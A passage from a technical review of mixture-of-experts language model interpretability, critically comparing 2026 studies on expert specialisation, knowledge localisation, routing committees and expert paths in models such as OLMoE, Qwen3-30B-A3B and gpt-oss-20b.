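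The numbers don't clearly support this conclusion. The features found only in the MoE were active more often than the shared ones, and those found only in the dense model were active less often. Narrowly specialized features should usually be active less often. Some of the "shared" features also pointed in opposite directions in the two models, so the categories are uncertain, and nobody checked what the features meant. The study used matched training, which the probing comparison lacked, but it measured layer outputs instead of neurons. Running the probing comparison on this pair of models would be an easy way to get both matched training and neuron-level measurements.

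Expert neurons are probably somewhat easier to interpret than neurons in dense layers. The toy models provide a reason to expect this, and the replication with balanced accuracy supports it. The size of the difference is unknown, because no comparison has given the two kinds of model the same tokens and the same number of chances.

### Does sparse routing spread knowledge out?

Single neurons in an MoE may stand for single concepts, but Wang and colleagues did not find the model's knowledge easy to locate and remove. They tested OLMoE and OLMo-7B on 906 simple facts and associations, such as which country has Paris as its capital, and counted how often the right answer was among the model's ten most likely next tokens. They then switched off the components that had contributed most to the answers.

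| Components switched off | Fall in score: OLMoE | Fall in score: OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Most important attention head | 0.1% | 16.5% |
| Ten most important attention heads | 9.4% | 50.4% |
| Top 1% of feed-forward neurons | 35.5% | 96.2% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that sparse routing leads a model to distribute its knowledge more widely. Yet they also found that learning was more concentrated in OLMoE than in OLMo-7B. On average, the 1% of feed-forward neurons that gained most in importance between checkpoints accounted for 49% of all gains in OLMoE and 26% in OLMo-7B.

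The attention results are a reason to doubt that routing explains the whole difference. Neither model has experts in its attention layers, yet OLMoE lost much less, even though ten heads are a larger share of its 256 than of OLMo-7B's 1,024. Routing elsewhere in the network might affect attention indirectly, but OLMoE's longer training and different data might also have made it more robust.

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, came closer to locating individual facts. They asked two MoEs the same questions in up to 42 languages and looked for experts that the router used more in languages where the model answered correctly. When they switched off the experts identified for a question, about 20 out of roughly 6,000, one model lost 48% of its correct answers to that question and the other lost 35.5%. The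 models lost about 5% when random sets of the same size were switched off, and about 7% with sets identified for other questions.

These experts were spread over many layers, and some failures may have gone unnoticed because the model produced the answer by another route. The method also works only on facts that a model gets right in some languages but not in others. Answers that were correct in more than 80% of languages were much harder to remove, so the results may understate how widely a model stores facts it recalls reliably.

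This is consistent with the probing results. A model could have a perfectly monosemantic neuron for the same fact in each of five experts. Each neuron would be easy to interpret, but removing one would change little, as with the networks of Csordás and colleagues that learned addition twice.

Even if an expert's neurons were easy to interpret, the expert as a whole might still be hard to interpret. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured how much each neuron in six MoEs contributed when the model processed text from several domains, including code, mathematics and medicine. For each type of text, they selected the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%.

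Some of this overlap arises because the router sends similar text to the same experts. To allow for that, Zhou and colleagues calculated the overlap they would expect if the same number of neurons were chosen at random within each expert. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher, so particular neurons recur, not just particular experts. They didn't test dense models, so the result can't show that MoEs are better in this respect, but it shows that neurons important for one domain often share an expert with neurons important for another.

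## What does a single expert in a language model do?

Knowing what each neuron in an expert responds to wouldn't necessarily tell a person what the expert as a whole does. But a model with a few thousand experts would be much easier to inspect if each one had a correct one-sentence description. Researchers who looked for such descriptions in 2026 came to different conclusions. An expert might handle:

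- a broad domain, such as biology or code
- a narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX
- a bundle of unrelated features, such as bruises and electronic components
- a region of the model's activation space that matches no human concept

### Broad domains

The evidence that experts specialize in broad domains comes mostly from counting how often the router picks each expert on text from labelled sources. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick note in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) that the developers of OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 found the router picking markedly different experts for different domains, while Mixtral's developers did not.

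Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde repeated the count for *RouterInterp* on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 24 layers of 32 experts, four of which run on each token. They used about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile and calculated

routing preference = (source's share of the expert's tokens) / (source's share of all tokens)

If GitHub supplies 10% of all tokens and 30% of an expert's tokens, that expert's preference for GitHub is 3. Most preferences were close to 1 or somewhat below it, although a few experts had high preferences for sources such as GitHub or ArXiv. If each source had its own experts, most preferences would be near zero and a few would be very high.

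These counts could easily miss a finer division. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, point out that a label such as "mathematics" applies to a whole document, while the router chooses experts for each token, and much of a word problem may be ordinary storytelling. Counts also treat an expert with a tiny router weight the same as one that produces most of the layer's output. And with only a handful of sources, they can't distinguish an expert on Java from one on web pages. The gpt-oss-20b result is therefore good evidence against a tidy division by source, but not against specialisation in general.

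### Narrow tasks

Herbst and colleagues labelled roughly a thousand experts in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, a model from Baidu. They ran about 62,500 snippets of 32 tokens through each model and scored every snippet by the most that the expert wrote to the residual stream on any one token:

score = maximum over tokens of g(x) × ‖E(x)‖

Here g(x) is the router weight and ‖E(x)‖ is the length of the expert's output vector. They kept the 40 highest-scoring snippets for each expert. An explainer model read 20 of them, along with the words the expert's output most directly promoted, and wrote a label of at most 12 words. A scorer model then used the label to distinguish ten more of the expert's snippets from ten from other experts in the same layer.

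Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B often exceeded 0.9. Some describe very narrow tasks. An expert in an early layer of OLMoE continues chemical names after fragments such as "amine", and one in a late layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the administrative divisions of Iran. Another OLMoE expert promotes terms from role-playing games, such as "raid" and "spell". Herbst and colleagues concluded that experts are fine-grained task specialists.

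The researchers' best example is an expert in OLMoE's last layer that closes LaTeX brackets. Its label had a perfect F1 score, but the mix of tokens the router sends to it is close to the layer's average. To measure this, the researchers sorted the vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens and compared each expert's mix of clusters with the average for its layer, both for the tokens the expert received and for the tokens it promoted. A score of 0 means the expert has the same mix as the layer, and 1 means no overlap.

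| OLMoE expert | Received: 10 clusters | Received: 5,000 clusters | Promoted: 10 clusters | Promoted: 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX bracket closer | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Asian and African names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The router often sends the role-playing expert common words such as "and" and "of", but the expert promotes game terms. Anyone who looked only at the tokens it receives would probably miss its speciality. The expert on names, by contrast, receives distinctive fragments of names but promotes a wide variety of other tokens.

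In late layers, the scores for promoted tokens were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with ten, and Herbst and colleagues took this as evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad domains. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because merging clusters can only hide differences between an expert and its layer. Finer clusters should therefore give higher scores for almost any expert, including one with a broad domain. The low scores with ten clusters are more informative, but those clusters don't necessarily correspond to domains, and one consists mostly of word stems.

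A good label should also predict what an expert does on new text. To test this, Herbst and colleagues picked ten random experts from each of three OLMoE layers. Using only each expert's label, a language model wrote 20 test cases, each with a trigger word on which the expert should run and a target word it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". The researchers then ranked the layer's 64 experts by direct logit attribution, which estimates how much each expert's output directly raises OLMoE's score for the target word.

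In most cases, the labelled expert was either the top contributor or among the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, it went unselected 80% of the time. But OLMoE runs eight of 64 experts on each token, so an expert can reach the top eight just by running and not lowering the target's score. A randomly chosen expert would be idle on 87.5% of tokens, so the 80% figure is unremarkable. The result is good evidence that the labels predict when experts run. The cases where the labelled expert ranked first are better evidence about what the experts output. Herbst and colleagues call the test causal, but they didn't switch any experts off, and direct attribution leaves out effects that pass through later layers.

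A more serious problem is that the explainer and the scorer were given only the snippets on which an expert wrote most strongly. Those 40 snippets are less than 0.1% of the total, but an average OLMoE expert runs on one token in eight. As with neurons, an expert could seem to have a single job when it responds most strongly and do many other things the rest of the time.

Lasy and colleagues used the same labelling method but tested the labels on ordinary text that the router had sent to each expert. Only 15% of the test passages were positive, and their scorer didn't count word overlap alone as a match. The average F1 score was 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. They caution that these scores are not directly comparable with the original ones. For example, a label that matches 80% of positive passages and 20% of negative ones has an F1 score of 0.80 when half the passages are positive,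 but 0.55 when 15% are. The rarity of positives might therefore explain about half of the fall, while the broader range of text and the stricter scorer would explain the rest.

Some low scores come from bad labels rather than incoherent experts. Herbst and colleagues describe an expert that the explainer labelled as handling verbs of "achievement and overcoming", based on words such as "defeat" and "prevail". The expert's job was simpler and also included "do", "call" and "raise" in the same grammatical position, so the label covered only a tenth of its test examples.

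### Dividing a layer's output among its experts

Zhuo and colleagues replaced whole snippets with features. They trained an SAE on the output of an MoE layer, so each latent represents something that the layer writes to the residual stream. The layer's output is a weighted sum of expert outputs, which means that the activation of any active latent can be divided exactly among the experts:

fᵢ = Σ gⱼ (wᵢ · uⱼ) + bᵢ

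In this equation, fᵢ is the activation of latent i, wᵢ is the direction that the SAE uses to detect it, and bᵢ is a constant. Expert j has output uⱼ and router weight gⱼ. Its contribution to latent i is gⱼ(wᵢ · uⱼ), with negative values set to zero. Its share is that contribution divided by the total for all active experts. The table shows a made-up case with three active experts.

| Expert | Router weight gⱼ | wᵢ · uⱼ | Contribution | Share |
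|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 14% |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | 86% |
| C | 0.2 | −1 | 0 | 0% |

Expert A has the largest router weight, but expert B is responsible for most of the latent's activation.

Zhuo and colleagues applied this to layers 4, 30 and 46 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs eight of 128 experts on each token. In layer 30, the largest share averaged 51%, while the largest router weight averaged only 23%. Part of this difference comes from sorting the shares by size. Even if eight experts divided a total at random, with every division equally likely, the largest share would average 34%.

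Averaging over 1.5 billion tokens better shows whether the same expert is responsible each time. Zhuo and colleagues called an expert dominant for a latent if the expert's average share was at least 20%. Exactly one expert was dominant for 57.4% of latents in layer 4, 62.1% in layer 30 and 56.7% in layer 46. In layer 30, 13.6% of latents had no dominant expert.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because each SAE has about a million latents, many extremely narrow. For example, a latent for Java import statements is active on tokens with similar vectors, and the router tends to send those tokens to the same experts whether or not the experts have coherent functions. The more important question is therefore whether the latents that one expert dominates have anything in common.

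An expert in layer 30 dominates about 9,000 latents on average. Zhuo and colleagues used a language model to describe up to 2,000 of these latents per expert. For four experts, they counted how many descriptions fit a theme.

| Expert | Theme | Share of its own latents | Share of other experts' latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
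| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

This is the best evidence that an expert in an ordinary language model can have a speciality a person would recognise. It concerns the expert's output and covers thousands of features instead of 40 strong examples. But these four experts were chosen as illustrations, and Zhuo and colleagues don't report the same percentage for the other 124.

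The full list of labels suggests that many experts are less coherent. At least a dozen of the 128 labels combine themes with no obvious connection, such as "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", "Python competitive programming and Star Wars" and "Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics". The labels may also hide smaller themes, because the language model was instructed to keep each one to nine words and drop the lightest themes if they didn't all fit.

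Grouping the labels gave 11 domains, including computing with 28 experts, text form with 21, and mathematics and reasoning with 20. Text form covers punctuation, web boilerplate and garbled characters, which a list of school subjects would leave out. The number of domains means little because the instructions asked for between six and 13. However, a separate measurement supports the grouping. Zhuo and colleagues compared every pair of experts by the latents that both dominate, and in 19 of the 20 pairs with the most overlap, both experts belonged to the same domain. Broad domains may therefore exist in this layer as loose groups of experts, which would explain why they sometimes appear in counts by source.

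The method also finds specialities that token lists miss. One latent of the algorithms-and-fitness expert is active only on the "<=" sign in the loop condition of a binary search. A list of that expert's tokens would include the sign but not show what it was used for.

The SAE for layer 30 does not explain 25% of the variance in the layer's output, so this analysis misses a substantial part of what the experts write. Zhuo and colleagues also note that an SAE can split one feature across several latents. An expert might therefore seem to have many features on one theme partly because the SAE divided that theme finely.

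### Bundles of unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues propose the superposed specialisation hypothesis, which is that each expert specialises in a collection of narrow features from unrelated subjects, much as a polysemantic neuron does. Text contains far more kinds of material than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several kinds. They give two reasons to expect the kinds a given expert handles to be unrelated.

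Interference is low when the subjects that share an expert's neurons rarely occur together. But grouping similar material may have an advantage that the argument about interference doesn't account for. Similar inputs may need similar processing, which a single expert could then learn once.

The other reason is load balancing. When training evens out the load within small batches, every expert receives some text on each subject. This should matter less in models that balance the load over a wider range of text.

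To test the hypothesis, Lasy and colleagues used SAEs trained on the residual stream. An expert's routing margin is its router score minus the lowest score it has to beat, so the expert runs when its margin is positive. They estimated how much removing each latent would reduce each expert's margin, then selected, for each expert, the 20 latents that most specifically supported choosing it. A language model described these latents, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning.

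An expert's 20 latents would all fall into one cluster if the expert had a single coherent domain, and into about 16.6 clusters if the latents were unrelated. The average was 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. Experts were therefore somewhat more coherent than random collections of latents, but closer to random than to a single theme.

Neither end of this scale is entirely fair. An expert on Java might have latents for import statements, databases and phone apps, and the algorithm could easily put these in different clusters. The random figure of 16.6 assumes that all 50 clusters are the same size. If ten clusters held 80% of the latents, 20 random latents would fall into only about 12 clusters, and the experts would hardly be more coherent than chance. Lasy and colleagues also assigned each latent to at most one expert. If several Java latents supported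 two experts, this rule could split them up and make both experts look more mixed. Drawing random sets from the actual latents under the same rule would give a better baseline.

Predicting the router's choice also took many features. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, a classifier had an F1 score of 0.28 when it used only the strongest latent on each token, and 0.79 when it used up to 128 latents. This is weaker evidence for bundles than it seems, because a router score is a dot product with the whole stream vector, and many features can affect it even if they all belong to one subject.

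The hypothesis leads to a different way of labelling experts, which Lasy and colleagues also call RouterInterp. The method selects 45 latents for each expert. For each latent, an explainer model takes passages where the latent is active and compares those where the expert runs with those where it doesn't. The model then writes one description of the expert, which can list several unrelated uses. For one expert in gpt-oss-20b, the description covers injuries such as bruises, technical notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

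| Method | F1 on gpt-oss-20b | F1 on OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict that the expert runs | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's 100 most common tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

RouterInterp gives the best descriptions by a clear margin, which supports the idea that a label should allow for several themes. An F1 score of 0.49 still leaves much of the routing unexplained. With one set of SAEs for gpt-oss-20b, experts ran on 47% of the passages that matched their descriptions, and the descriptions missed 36% of the passages on which the experts ran. Using 45 latents instead of 25 added only about 0.03 to the score but made the descriptions about 90 tokens longer. A long list of unrelated uses may be accurate, but it is far from the one-sentence description that Stevens and colleagues wanted for a module.

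### Regions of activation space

Wang and colleagues start from the router instead of the experts. Because router scores are usually dot products with the token's vector, tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores. They express this as a bound. If P is the matrix of router vectors, and h₁ and h₂ are the vectors of two tokens, then

‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ × ‖Π(h₁ − h₂)‖ + remainder

Π keeps only the main directions in which the model's token vectors vary, and the remainder covers the other directions. When the remainder is small, two tokens close together along the main directions have nearly the same router scores.

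Similar tokens have similar router scores, but dissimilar tokens can have similar scores too. In the earlier example with four experts, the router vectors are (0.5, 0), (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). The token (1, 1) goes to experts 2 and 4, as does the nearby token (1.1, 1). The token (0, 3) also goes to experts 2 and 4, although it is much further from (1, 1).

Wang and colleagues found this pattern in the middle layers of five MoE models, for all pairs of tokens in 16 passages of web text. When they compared 100 passages of web text with 100 of mathematics, passages with more similar average vectors used more similar experts, and pairs from different datasets tended to have less similar vectors. In their view, experts seem to specialise by domain because the model represents mathematics and web text differently and the router chooses experts based on those representations.

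Their own results show that similarity isn't necessary to explain similar expert use, although they describe it as both necessary and sufficient. It isn't strictly sufficient either, because a small difference in scores can change which experts are selected. When they kept only the 1,200 most important of 2,048 directions, the sixth-ranked expert changed on more than 40% of tokens, although the top-ranked expert was much more stable.

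They also offer an explanation for the effect of load balancing. Suppose that the vectors of all tokens in a batch share a component μ:

hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ

where ξᵢ is what distinguishes token i. If the router responded to μ, it would favour the same experts on every token. The balancing loss therefore pushes it to give μ the same score for every expert, so that μ no longer affects the choice. In a batch of chemistry text, μ could include whatever marks the text as chemistry, and the router would learn to ignore it. This fits the finding that small batches suppress specialisation by domain, but Wang and colleagues didn't train models to test it. They did find that the router of gpt-oss-20b, which trained with a balancing loss, suppresses the shared direction in deeper layers, while the routers of two models without such a loss don't. Those two models also used a different training algorithm, which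 could be the real cause.

They also argue that the resulting patterns don't match what people expect. They took solutions by 60 models to 30 questions from a mathematics competition and measured which experts three MoEs used on each solution. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the routing, and compared the sets by dividing the number of experts in both by the number in either. The sets overlapped by about 60% for solutions to the same question by different models, and by about as much for solutions to different questions by the same model.

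This shows that the question doesn't determine which experts run, but it is only weak evidence that the pattern has no human meaning. Both comparisons involve competition mathematics, so they can't show whether experts separate mathematics from anything else. Solutions by different models also differ in wording and layout. If many experts handle punctuation, formatting and phrasing, as the labels from Qwen3-30B-A3B suggest, changing the model that wrote the solution could easily affect which experts run as much as changing the question.

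Another experiment used pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as asking for an explanation in plain or mathematical language. The model used almost the same experts to process both prompts in a pair. Once it began to answer, its choice of experts stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the researchers couldn't tell from the prompts which would happen. Anyone who labels experts using only prompts could therefore miss much of what those experts do.

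In its last layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts to read prompts as different as a difficult exam question and a history of Wimbledon. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers barely worsened its predictions on prompts, but made them much worse on generated text. Wang and colleagues suspect this happens because the model begins its reasoning in much the same way whatever the prompt, and its last layers are already preparing that opening as it reads. ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B showed no comparable effect. If they are right, the pattern can be explained simply in human terms, but by the coming output rather than the subject of the prompt.

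Some researchers conclude that understanding expert specialisation is at least as hard as understanding the geometry of a model's internal vectors. That is probably true if the goal is to explain every routing decision. But experts may still have jobs that people can describe, since the vectors themselves contain features that people can partly describe.

### How far the results conflict

The geometric account is compatible with the other three. A router that follows similarity could send an expert only Java, but it could also easily send a bundle, such as Java and contract law. If Java points along (1, 0) and contract law along (0, 1), both get the same score from an expert with the router vector (1, 1), although they have nothing in common. To show that a region has no human meaning, researchers would need to find that good descriptions of its features can't predict when the expert runs,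 but RouterInterp's descriptions predict this moderately well.

The disagreement between narrow tasks and bundles is more substantial, but the studies differ in several ways that could explain it.

| Study | Models | What it measured | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbst and colleagues | OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5, Qwen3 | Snippets with the expert's strongest output, and the words it promotes | Narrow task |
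| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3 | Features that the expert writes | Subfield of a domain |
| *RouterInterp* | gpt-oss-20b, OLMoE | Features that lead the router to select the expert | Bundle |

Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each layer, compared with 64 in OLMoE and 32 in gpt-oss-20b, so each of its experts could have a narrower function. Depth could matter too, because the detailed labels from Zhuo and colleagues come from about two thirds of the way through the model, while the cluster counts in *RouterInterp* come from the deepest layer tested in each model.

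These differences can't explain everything, because Herbst and colleagues and Lasy and colleagues both labelled experts in layers 11 and 15 of OLMoE. The main difference there is between the inputs that select an expert and the output it produces. The expert that closes brackets receives a wide range of tokens and performs one operation on them, so a study of its inputs might correctly describe a bundle, and a study of its outputs a narrow task. Lasy and colleagues suggest that experts may group inputs that need similar processing, even if their meanings differ.

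This can't be the whole explanation either, since the outputs of some experts that Zhuo and colleagues studied also cover unrelated themes. Experts probably range from those with one clear job, such as handling Java, to those with several unrelated jobs, and the choice of examples determines which kind a study finds. Specialization in a broad domain is the least likely explanation of what a single expert does.

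Two of the three methods in the table also depend on SAEs, as do the most detailed descriptions of experts so far. Modularity was supposed to make this post hoc tool unnecessary, and Herbst and colleagues proposed treating experts as the unit of analysis partly to avoid training a second network for every layer. Zhuo and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on about 3.2 billion tokens. Lasy and colleagues found that routing was hardest to predict in the layer of gpt-oss-20b where the SAE was least accurate.

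### A test that would separate the answers

OLMoE would be a good model for a direct test, because it is fully open and two of the studies have already labelled its experts. For every expert in a layer, researchers could:

1. Sample tokens at random from all those that the router sends to the expert, instead of taking the strongest examples.
2. Train one SAE on the layer's input and another on its output, then find the latents that predict when the expert runs and the latents that it dominates.
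3. Count the themes in each set with the same clusters, and compare the counts with those for random sets of latents from the same SAE.
4. Write labels from both sets under the same instructions, and test on new text whether they predict when the expert runs and what it writes.
5. Switch the expert off and record which kinds of text the model then predicts less well.

| If an expert is | Features that select it | Features that it writes | Effect of switching it off |
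|---|---|---|---|
| A broad domain specialist | Related | Related | Worse across the whole domain |
| A narrow task specialist | Related or mixed | Closely related | Worse on one task |
| A bundle | Unrelated | Unrelated | Worse on several unrelated kinds of text |
| A region without human meaning | Labels fail | Labels fail | Worse on text that no label predicts |

Switching experts off matters because the other measurements show only correlations or direct effects. Zhuo and colleagues predict that removing an expert should mainly affect the latents it dominates, but they haven't tested this. Researchers should also report results for each expert instead of an average, because an average of 11 themes could mean that every expert covers a bundle of themes, or that a few experts are clear specialists and many show no pattern.

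## Are groups or sequences of experts easier to interpret than single ones?

If many experts handle bundles of unrelated features, a single expert may be the wrong thing to study. Each token passes through dozens of layers and uses several experts in each, so we could instead try to interpret groups of experts within a layer, or the sequence of experts a token visits. Researchers proposed both approaches in 2026.

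### A standing committee in each layer

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, looked for groups of experts that run regardless of subject. They tested OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam whose 57 subjects they sorted into nine areas, such as physics and the humanities. For each area and layer, they ranked the experts by average router weight. An expert qualified if it ranked among the top k (the number that run on each token) in more than 80% of the areas, or at least eight of the nine. They kept the qualifying experts with the best combinations of high average rank and steady rank, and called this group the layer's standing committee.

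Different areas had mostly the same top experts. When the top-k sets for two areas were compared, an average of 87% of the experts in either set were in both, in all three models. In the nine layers that the paper highlights, committees of two to five experts received between 30% and 70.5% of the routing weight. Wang and colleagues concluded that a small core of experts handles reasoning and syntax, while the others supply knowledge of particular subjects.

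The layers the paper highlights are more centralised than most. According to its full tables, the committee has more than half the weight in only 15 of the 90 layers, and in none of OLMoE's. In 21 layers, the "committee" is a single expert.

Even 70.5% is less striking than it sounds. The percentages appear to be shares of the weight among the experts that run. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's router picks six experts per token, so four experts that always ran and shared the weight equally with the other two would have 67% of it. The paper also reports Gini coefficients, which are 0 when all experts get equal weight and approach 1 when a few get nearly everything. These too are close to what equal sharing among a fixed set of k experts would give:

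| Model | Experts picked per token | Gini if the same experts always shared equally | Gini reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0.875 | 0.896 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.906 | 0.921 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.938 | 0.947 |

So the real finding is that the router keeps picking the same experts, not that it gives them unusually large weights.

### Is the committee only for exam questions?

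By default, Wang and colleagues recorded the routing at the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice prompts usually end in the same words, such as "Answer:", and the model must always choose a letter next. The router may therefore have received nearly the same input for all nine areas.

Other studies suggest that this matters. *Semantic Parallelism* (2025) found that each token in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B tends to go to a small, stable set of experts, even when the context changes. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) found that routing for identical tokens was very similar in a model's first layer (0.83 similarity) and less so in the middle layers, where context has more influence. But exam questions also share some context across subjects, so the standing committee could be the group of experts the model uses when preparing to answer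 any multiple-choice question. Repeating the analysis on every token of the same prompts would be an easy way to check.

Among the other tokens Wang and colleagues looked at, words such as "Which", "Suppose" and "the" often went to committee members, while technical terms had no stable experts. However, they counted a token as reliably using an expert only if it did so in at least three of the nine areas. A chemical symbol rarely appears in that many, so it would probably fail this test even if it always went to the same expert.

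They also repeated the analysis on ordinary web text, which doesn't end in a shared phrase. This test used only DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 1,000 samples in ten languages, sorted into four language groups instead of subjects. The committees were again small, with one to four experts and 12% to 66% of the weight. But across the 14 layers reported, only eight of the 28 committee places went to experts that were also on the MMLU committee for that layer. Chance alone would produce about one match, so some experts probably are widely used. Most of the membership still changed with the text, which is hard to reconcile with a single core that handles everything.

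*Shape Mutating Expert Compression* (Chakrabarti, Roy and colleagues, 2026) found a more varied structure by recording which experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B ran together on 13 datasets. The experts formed stable groups. Some groups were active on all kinds of text, while others were strongly tied to one kind, especially code or mathematics. On Wikipedia text, the busiest half of the experts handled 94.5% of the visits, so routing was uneven, but less centralised than a committee of three would suggest.

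Experts that ran together didn't have similar weights. The correlation was at most 0.21 for the matrix that helps determine which of an expert's neurons are active, and practically zero for the other two matrices. Chakrabarti and colleagues infer that these experts respond to similar contexts but compute different things. A label such as "code" would then describe when a group runs, but not what its members do.

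### What masking the committee showed

Wang and colleagues tested whether committees matter by masking them in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. The share of correct MMLU answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 19%, depending on the layer, and the share of questions without an answer rose from 3% to at least 33%.

The drops in accuracy are so large that they cast doubt on the test. A model that had lost its knowledge but could still pick one of four letters would get about 25% right. With the committee in layer 26 masked, the model answered 62% of the questions and got only about one in 20 of those right. Masking may have broken the model's output rather than removed a particular skill.

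Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare this with masking random experts. Su, Li and colleagues (2025) made that comparison on the same model, for a different set of experts, in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*. The intact model scored 55.0% on MMLU. It scored 55.1% with random experts removed and 41.8% with two "super experts" removed. These two write extreme values to the residual stream, and the attention layers rely on those values to distribute attention. An expert can therefore be essential without handling reasoning, syntax or any subject.

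Masking the committee in layer 10, which has one member, reduced accuracy from 39% to 9%. This result is more puzzling because Su and colleagues got a much smaller fall by removing both super experts. One possible cause of the larger fall is that Wang and colleagues scaled up the remaining router weights after masking. Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) report in *What We Keep of What We Forget* that DeepSeek-V2-Lite was trained without this kind of rescaling, and that adding it after removing experts lowered the model's score by 0.8 to 8.5 percentage points. That is probably too little to explain the whole fall. Masking equally active experts outside the committee, with and without rescaling, would show how much of the fall is specific to the committee.

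### What the router can read

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, looked across layers instead. They started from the fact that a router sees only a small part of the residual stream. It calculates

scores = Rh

where h is the token's vector and the rows of R are the router's vectors for the experts. If some part of h is at right angles to every row, its dot products with them are all zero, so it can't affect the scores. Any vector therefore splits into two parts:

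h = h_visible + h_blind, where Rh_blind = 0

The visible part is the projection of h onto the space spanned by the rows of R. To calculate it, Ye and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which finds unit vectors v₁, v₂ and so on that are at right angles to each other and span the same space as the rows. Then

h_visible = Σ (vᵢ · h) vᵢ

and the blind part is whatever remains.

For example, suppose the stream has three dimensions and the router has two experts, whose vectors are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The token h = (3, 1, 2) scores 4 and 2. Its visible part is (2, 2, 2), which has the same scores, and its blind part is (1, −1, 0), which scores zero for both experts. Adding any multiple of (1, −1, 0) to the token does not change the routing.

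In real models, each router can read only a small part of the stream. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and a stream width of 2,048, so each router can read at most 128 dimensions, or about 6% of the stream. In gpt-oss-20b, the limit is 32 of 2,880 dimensions, or about 1%.

This split applies to only one router at a time. The selected experts process both parts, and the next layer's router reads different directions. Ye and colleagues trained probes on six models to predict the router's first-choice expert. Probes on the visible part predicted the same layer's choice about 99% of the time, but the next layer's only about 35% of the time. Probes on the blind part predicted the next layer's choice 65% to 75% of the time. In their interpretation, experts turn content that one router can't read into a signal for the next. Probes on the blind part also predicted the same layer's choice about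 67% of the time, although the blind part can't influence that choice.

They also found that the text's language and the token's identity and position were mostly in the blind part, particularly in the middle layers. This could explain why experts often don't correspond to such categories. But in Qwen3-30B-A3B the blind part has at least 15 times as many dimensions as the visible part, which makes it easier for a probe to find information there. A fairer comparison would use a random part of the stream with as many dimensions as the visible part.

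### How coarse choices combine

A choice among 32 experts carries at most five bits of information, since 2⁵ = 32. A sequence of choices can be much more precise if different layers sort tokens differently.

Suppose that, in three successive layers, one expert receives words about food and sport, the next receives words for substances and legal terms, and the third receives words about health and geography. Each expert handles unrelated subjects, but "cholesterol" fits all three experts, while "football" fits only the first. If each expert received 1/32 of the tokens and the layers sorted them independently, only one token in 32,768 would visit all three. If every layer sorted tokens in the same way, the second and third layers' choices of expert would add no information about the token.

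Ye and colleagues found that the visible part of the stream changes substantially from one layer to the next, while the blind part stays fairly stable. Neighbouring routers therefore base their choices on different information. Ye and colleagues use this to explain how single experts can be polysemantic while expert paths, the sequences of experts that tokens visit, are monosemantic.

Their main example is the colon. They traced 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, recording only the first-choice expert in each layer. Some colons marked a variable's type in computer code, as in "a: int", some introduced a list or statement, and some separated hours from minutes. The three uses followed visibly different paths, although the token was identical. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a similar result for the word "bank" in a specially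 designed model. The sets of experts used for "bank" in "muddy river bank" and in "The central bank" overlapped by only 14% in the first two routing steps.

These results seem to conflict with the finding in *Semantic Parallelism* that tokens use the same experts whatever the context. Both could be true if most tokens serve much the same function each time and the colon is an exception. The colon example doesn't separate the effect of the colon's function from that of its surroundings, because type annotations occur in code and the other two uses mostly in prose. The example would be more convincing if colons for type annotations and colons in lists of data took different paths within the same program.

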